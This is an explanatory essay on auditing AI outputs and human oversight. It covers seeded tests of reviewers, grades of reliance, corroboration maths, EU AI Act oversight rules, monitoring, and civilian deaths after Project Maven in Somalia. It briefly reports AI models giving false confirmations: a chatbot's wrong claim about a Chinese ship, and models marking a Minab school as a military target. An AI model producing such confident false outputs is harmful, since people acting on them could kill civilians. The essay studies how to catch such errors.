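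One objection to seeding is that it changes the performance it is meant to measure. Seeds make targets more common, and earlier research cited by Matzen and colleagues shows that people are better at finding common targets than rare ones. Interpreters who know about the seeds may also take more care. The test score could therefore be much better than the interpreters' performance on real pits.

The first part of this objection matters little for alerts, because about 15 per cent of real alerts contain a pit, and adding 30 seeded pits and 30 look-alikes raises that only to 17 per cent. But only about one in 5,000 silent tiles contains a pit, so ten seeded pits among 2,000 silent tiles make pits roughly 25 times as common as usual. The agency should treat the resulting score as the best that its interpreters are likely to do on silent tiles. Laboratory tests can distort the rate even more.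 Al-Bazzaz and colleagues deliberately took half their scans from women with cancer, to study how such a high share affects radiologists. In the ordinary-reading group of the MASAI trial, radiologists found cancer in about one in 200 women.

If the agency seeds the work permanently, the extra care that seeding prompts becomes part of normal work, and the score is measured under the same conditions in which interpreters judge real tiles. The score would be misleading if the agency ran seeds for one announced month and then stopped. Because people who expect more pits may also mistake more ponds for pits, the agency should watch whether wasted flights increase under permanent seeding.

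The test fails if interpreters can recognise the test tiles seeded among the real ones. They may notice that a tile has an old date or comes from a district outside their usual area. If they spend a minute on each seeded tile and 20 seconds on each real one, they can probably tell which are which.

A stronger check uses the drones that the agency already sends to 50 randomly chosen rejected alerts each month. Suppose interpreters reject 5 per cent of the seeded pits. If they reject real pits at the same rate, that is nine a month, along with about 798 false alerts, and a year's 600 flights should find about seven pits. If they reject 10 per cent of real pits, the flights should find about 13. Finding 13 when the expected number was seven would be unlikely to happen by chance, and the auditor should then use the rejection rate estimated from the flights and replace the seeded pits with ones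 that are harder to recognise.

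## Deciding whether to rely on an output, and checking afterwards

The auditor now has error rates for the system and its reviewers, and the agency has to decide how people may use the outputs. Suppose the team has tested the system on another 50 known pits, bringing the total to 100, and the system has found 90 of them, with an interval of 83 to 94 per cent. That meets the agency's minimum of 80 per cent. But the system found 78 of the 80 pits near rivers and only 12 of the 20 in the interior. The interval for the interior is 39 to 78 per cent, entirely below the minimum, so a single decision about the system would be wrong for part of the forest.

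### Four grades of reliance

The auditor grades each use of the outputs separately, and the same system can have all four grades at once.

| Grade | What people may do | Forest example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Nothing that depends on the output | Treating the interior as free of mining because there are no alerts |
| Direct further collection | Look again with another sensor or a visit | Sending a drone to a tile with an alert |
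| Use with independent corroboration | Act once a separate source agrees | Sending inspectors by boat when low cloud grounds the drones |
| Rely within stated limits | Act without checking each output | Cancelling dry-season patrols on stretches of river without alerts |

The auditor chooses a grade by comparing the worse end of the measured interval with the limit the agency set for that action. Near rivers, the system's sensitivity could be as low as 91 per cent. If interpreters rejected a tenth of the correct alerts, it would fall to 82 per cent, which still meets the limit. The precision of the alerts could be as low as 12 per cent, but a drone flight is worth its cost at 2 per cent.

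Outputs graded for one use tend to be relied on later for more serious ones. An alert that was good enough to justify launching a drone can end up in a prosecutor's file, where nobody remembers what it was for. The software should therefore print the permitted use on every alert and on any report that draws on it, so that reformatting can't hide it, as it did with the chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship.

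### The page the decision-maker reads

The agency's director won't read the whole audit record. A one-page statement can give the director what the decision needs, with the record attached.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What decision is this for? | Whether AI alerts can replace dry-season river patrols |
| What may we do? | Cancel those patrols, and send a drone to every alert that interpreters haven't rejected |
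| What may we not do? | Cancel patrols in the interior, or arrest or fine anyone because of an alert |
| How often are alerts right? | About 15 in 100 contain a pit (12 to 20), before interpreters review them |
| How many pits will we miss? | After review, about 12 in 100 near rivers (11 to 18) and 46 in 100 in the interior (30 to 65) |
| What have we not tested? | Floods, smoke, and pits that miners have tried to hide |
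| Which version does this cover? | Model 4.2 at a threshold of 0.50 |
| Who disagrees? | The head ranger expects miners to move inland once the river patrols stop |
| When does this expire? | 30 November, or earlier if the agency has to repeat the audit |
| Who signs? | The auditor for the figures, the director for the decision |

The ranges for missed pits are calculated as if the interpreters' rejection rate were exactly 10 per cent, so the true ranges are somewhat wider. The head ranger's objection is worth including because no test on past images could settle it. The director might accept the audit and still move some river patrols inland.

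### What a second source adds

Suppose low cloud has grounded the drones. A boat trip costs much more than a flight, so the agency requires at least an even chance of finding a pit, and an alert alone has only a 15 per cent chance. Radar could still supply the corroboration. The calculation uses odds, here 15 correct alerts to 85 false ones:

new odds = old odds × (share of correct alerts the source confirms ÷ share of false alerts it confirms)

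If radar shows freshly disturbed ground at 80 per cent of the correct alerts and 8 per cent of the false ones, it is ten times as likely to confirm a correct alert as a false one. The odds that a confirmed alert is correct are then 150 to 85, a chance of about 64 per cent. In a month's alerts, radar would confirm 144 of the 180 correct ones and about 80 of the 998 false ones.

The remaining 954 alerts would still include 36 pits, or nearly 4 per cent. The agency shouldn't send a boat to these, but it should fly drones over them when the weather clears.

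A second AI model that examines the same satellite image adds far less, because the first model's false alerts are the empty tiles that look most like pits. The second model might report 80 per cent of those tiles and 90 per cent of pits. The correct ratio to put into the formula is then 90 to 80, which raises the chance of a pit only from 15 to about 17 per cent. Across the whole forest, the second model might report just 1 per cent of empty tiles. Using that rate instead would give a ratio of 90 to 1 and wrongly put the chance of a pit at 94 per cent.

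The auditor therefore has to test a second source on the system's own alerts, and can use the 300 that the team has already checked. The auditor should also ask whether one mistake could have produced both reports, as happens when two databases copy the same old entry.

A newer image doesn't guarantee independence either. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news article, describes a test in which the research institute Vals AI gave current AI models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025. One image showed a playground with children. When asked to mark military targets, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of the ordinary tests, though rates differed widely between developers. The request itself may have encouraged models to find targets. Still, a planner who used such a model to check the outdated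 database entry could easily have received a false confirmation.

Several independent sources can support a much stronger claim. If the chance that a case is real starts at 15 per cent, confirmation from two sources that are each ten times more likely to confirm a real case than a false one would raise it to about 95 per cent, and confirmation from three would raise it to 99.4 per cent. The commander in the earlier example, who requires 99 per cent before a strike, would need all three to agree.

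### When there is little time

A reviewer can open the original image, read its date, see when someone last checked the database entry, and compare the claim with the document it cites within minutes. A phone call may settle who owns a site. Officials caught the error about the Chinese ship by examining the underlying intelligence while aircraft were reportedly already in the air. Measuring a miss rate or inspecting a remote site takes longer, so the agency has to do that work before an emergency.

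The argument against further checks is that delay also does harm. The US military makes a version of this case. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI, and Hindustan Times reports that the wider push is meant to make battlefield decisions faster, such as which targets to strike. The argument is sometimes right, even in the forest example. If the agency waited six days for a radar pass before launching any drones, the 180 pits in the month's alerts would do about €360,000 of further damage. Even a perfect radar check would save only about €200,000 in wasted flights, so the agency should launch the drones at once.

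When an error could kill people, the comparison has the same form. A check is worth the wait if

chance the output is wrong × share of wrong outputs the check catches × harm of acting wrongly > chance the output is right × harm of the delay

Suppose a navy has a report, 90 per cent likely to be right, that a boat is about to attack a ship. A ten-minute check would catch 80 per cent of wrong reports and never clear a real attacker. If the navy would otherwise fire, the check has an 8 per cent chance of stopping it from firing on an innocent boat. If firing on an innocent boat would be as bad as losing the ship, the check is worth making unless the delay raises a real attacker's chance of success by more than about 9 percentage points. The navy should therefore check if the boat is an hour away, but may have to fire if it is two minutes away.

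This argument is much weaker for fixed sites. The school in Minab had stood behind its own fence for about ten years, and the hurry came from the planned size of the first attack. Planners can check fixed sites in peacetime and remove any they haven't rechecked recently from the target list. When some action can't wait, people can often start with a reversible one, such as following a ship instead of boarding it.

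### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also lists awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI outputs.

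The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. According to the Act's recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this is because of the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police are among the main users of face recognition, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

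Two confirmations also help less if both people make the same mistake. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, untrained volunteers wrongly accepted 21 per cent of the hardest false matches. Two volunteers judging independently would both accept about 4 per cent, but if the same lookalikes fooled both, the figure could stay at 21 per cent. Requiring two confirmations would also reject more true matches. The volunteers accepted 67 per cent of true matches, so two judging independently would both accept only about 45 per cent.

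None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. The date for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

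Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does apply if an army lends such a system to the police for ordinary law enforcement. Mining detection is probably not on the high-risk list, so the forest agency would have to adopt similar rules voluntarily.

US intelligence reports have to meet the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. The directive also assigns percentage ranges to probability terms. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, which would fit an alert that radar has confirmed. An unconfirmed alert, at 15 per cent, would be "very unlikely" to contain a pit, and a reader who sees only those words could well ignore it, even though it justifies a drone flight.

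These standards apply to a finished report whether or not a chatbot helped write it, but they don't set out how to test the chatbot's answer. The case of the Chinese ship showed that no common US rule does either. Experts cited by Hindustan Times say parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. Hegseth's strategy is to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models. A common rule could require a named person to check a claim against its source whenever an action depends on it, and to record the result. The rule needn't prescribe one test for every tool.

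### Monitoring after the decision

Once people act on outputs, the agency records each output, what they did about it and what they found. It also follows up a sample of cases where nobody acted, including both alerts and tiles with no alert.

Some outcomes stay uncertain, and the agency should count these separately. The US military's record in Somalia shows why. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* describes reports that 10 to 12 civilians died near Jamaame in November 2025. US Africa Command confirmed carrying out strikes in the area, but concluded that the evidence of civilian harm did not meet its standard of proof. It did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there, but its data covered both ground fighting and airstrikes and couldn't show who caused each one.

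If an organisation counts only proven errors, it treats unresolved cases as successes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US action killed 91 to 167 civilians, based on incidents that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The auditor should therefore give the best and worst possible error rates, as with the tiles that the field team couldn't check.

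The agency can also track the number of alerts, which it expects to be 1,178 a month. If alerts occurred independently at a steady rate, the monthly count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, or about 34. Control limits are usually set three standard deviations above and below the expected count, which here gives roughly 1,075 and 1,281. The count would fall outside these limits by chance only about once in 30 years, so a count of 1,350 would be a good reason to investigate.

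Real alerts often come in groups, though. If each muddy riverbank caused ten alerts at once, the standard deviation would be about 108 and the limits roughly 850 and 1,500. The agency should therefore set its limits from the variation in ordinary months, separately for the wet and dry seasons. A slow drift may stay inside the limits for a long time, but eight months in a row above the average would suggest one.

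Alert counts are nearly useless for detecting missed pits. If sensitivity fell from 90 to 40 per cent, the system would find 80 pits a month instead of 180. With 998 false alerts, the expected total would be 1,078 alerts, still just inside the narrower limits. A drop in confirmed pits from 180 to 80 would be obvious, but it could also mean that miners had left. To tell the difference, the agency can run the system every month on the same stored images of known pits, and also check whether the live images have changed.

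Some changes should trigger a new audit regardless of the counts, including a new model version, threshold or sensor, or the use of alerts in a new region or for a new decision. After a serious error, the affected use should be suspended until the auditor has traced the cause. After a small change, such as reprocessed images, rerunning the system on the known pits may be enough. The director should agree to these triggers beforehand, because it is hard to withdraw a system once people have reorganised their work around it.

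### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Project Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, which records civilian harm in war, and the news site The Intercept published an analysis by the journalist Namir Shabibi of what happened after the US military introduced AI targeting in Somalia. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Project Maven's image-recognition models reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, a date he takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. He compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. The counts below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's version, and the last row is calculated from them.

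| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about 6 to 8 percentage points, but with so few strikes the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points, so chance could explain that rise.

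In The Intercept, Shabibi finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His finding is narrower than the article's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which may suggest that AI caused the deaths. Bot Mutiny quotes his caveat that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

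US policy had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that Trump's directive let US forces kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas during most of Obama's presidency the suspect also had to threaten the United States. The directive also required less coordination between military and intelligence agencies before a strike. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more.

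The timing suggests that Maven did not start the surge. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation and 47 in 2018, according to SpaceWar, or just under four a month both in the nine months before Maven arrived and in the year after. The rate rose sharply only in early 2019, with 24 strikes in two months. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 under Biden, even though the military kept using Maven.

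The new rules are a weaker explanation for the higher toll per strike. Mail & Guardian reports that Amnesty counted 14 strikes in 2016, so about two-thirds of the strikes in Shabibi's "before" period probably took place after the designation. Commanders may have taken time to use their new freedom, or the targets may have changed. Local reporting may also have improved, which would raise the recorded toll without any change in the strikes.

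Low accuracy could have contributed too. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected under 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times under 10 per cent. But those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The statement that Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures, and the article includes no Pentagon response. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia when Airwars first published its data on the country in 2020.

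Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was treating it as a threat.

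Before-and-after counts can't show how many civilians would have died in Somalia without Maven, so they don't rule out that it saved lives. A better comparison would use strikes from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets, some with Maven's help and some without. Only the military has those records. Even if it released them all, and half of the 153 later strikes had used Maven, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, about 13 percentage points or more, in the share of strikes that harmed civilians.
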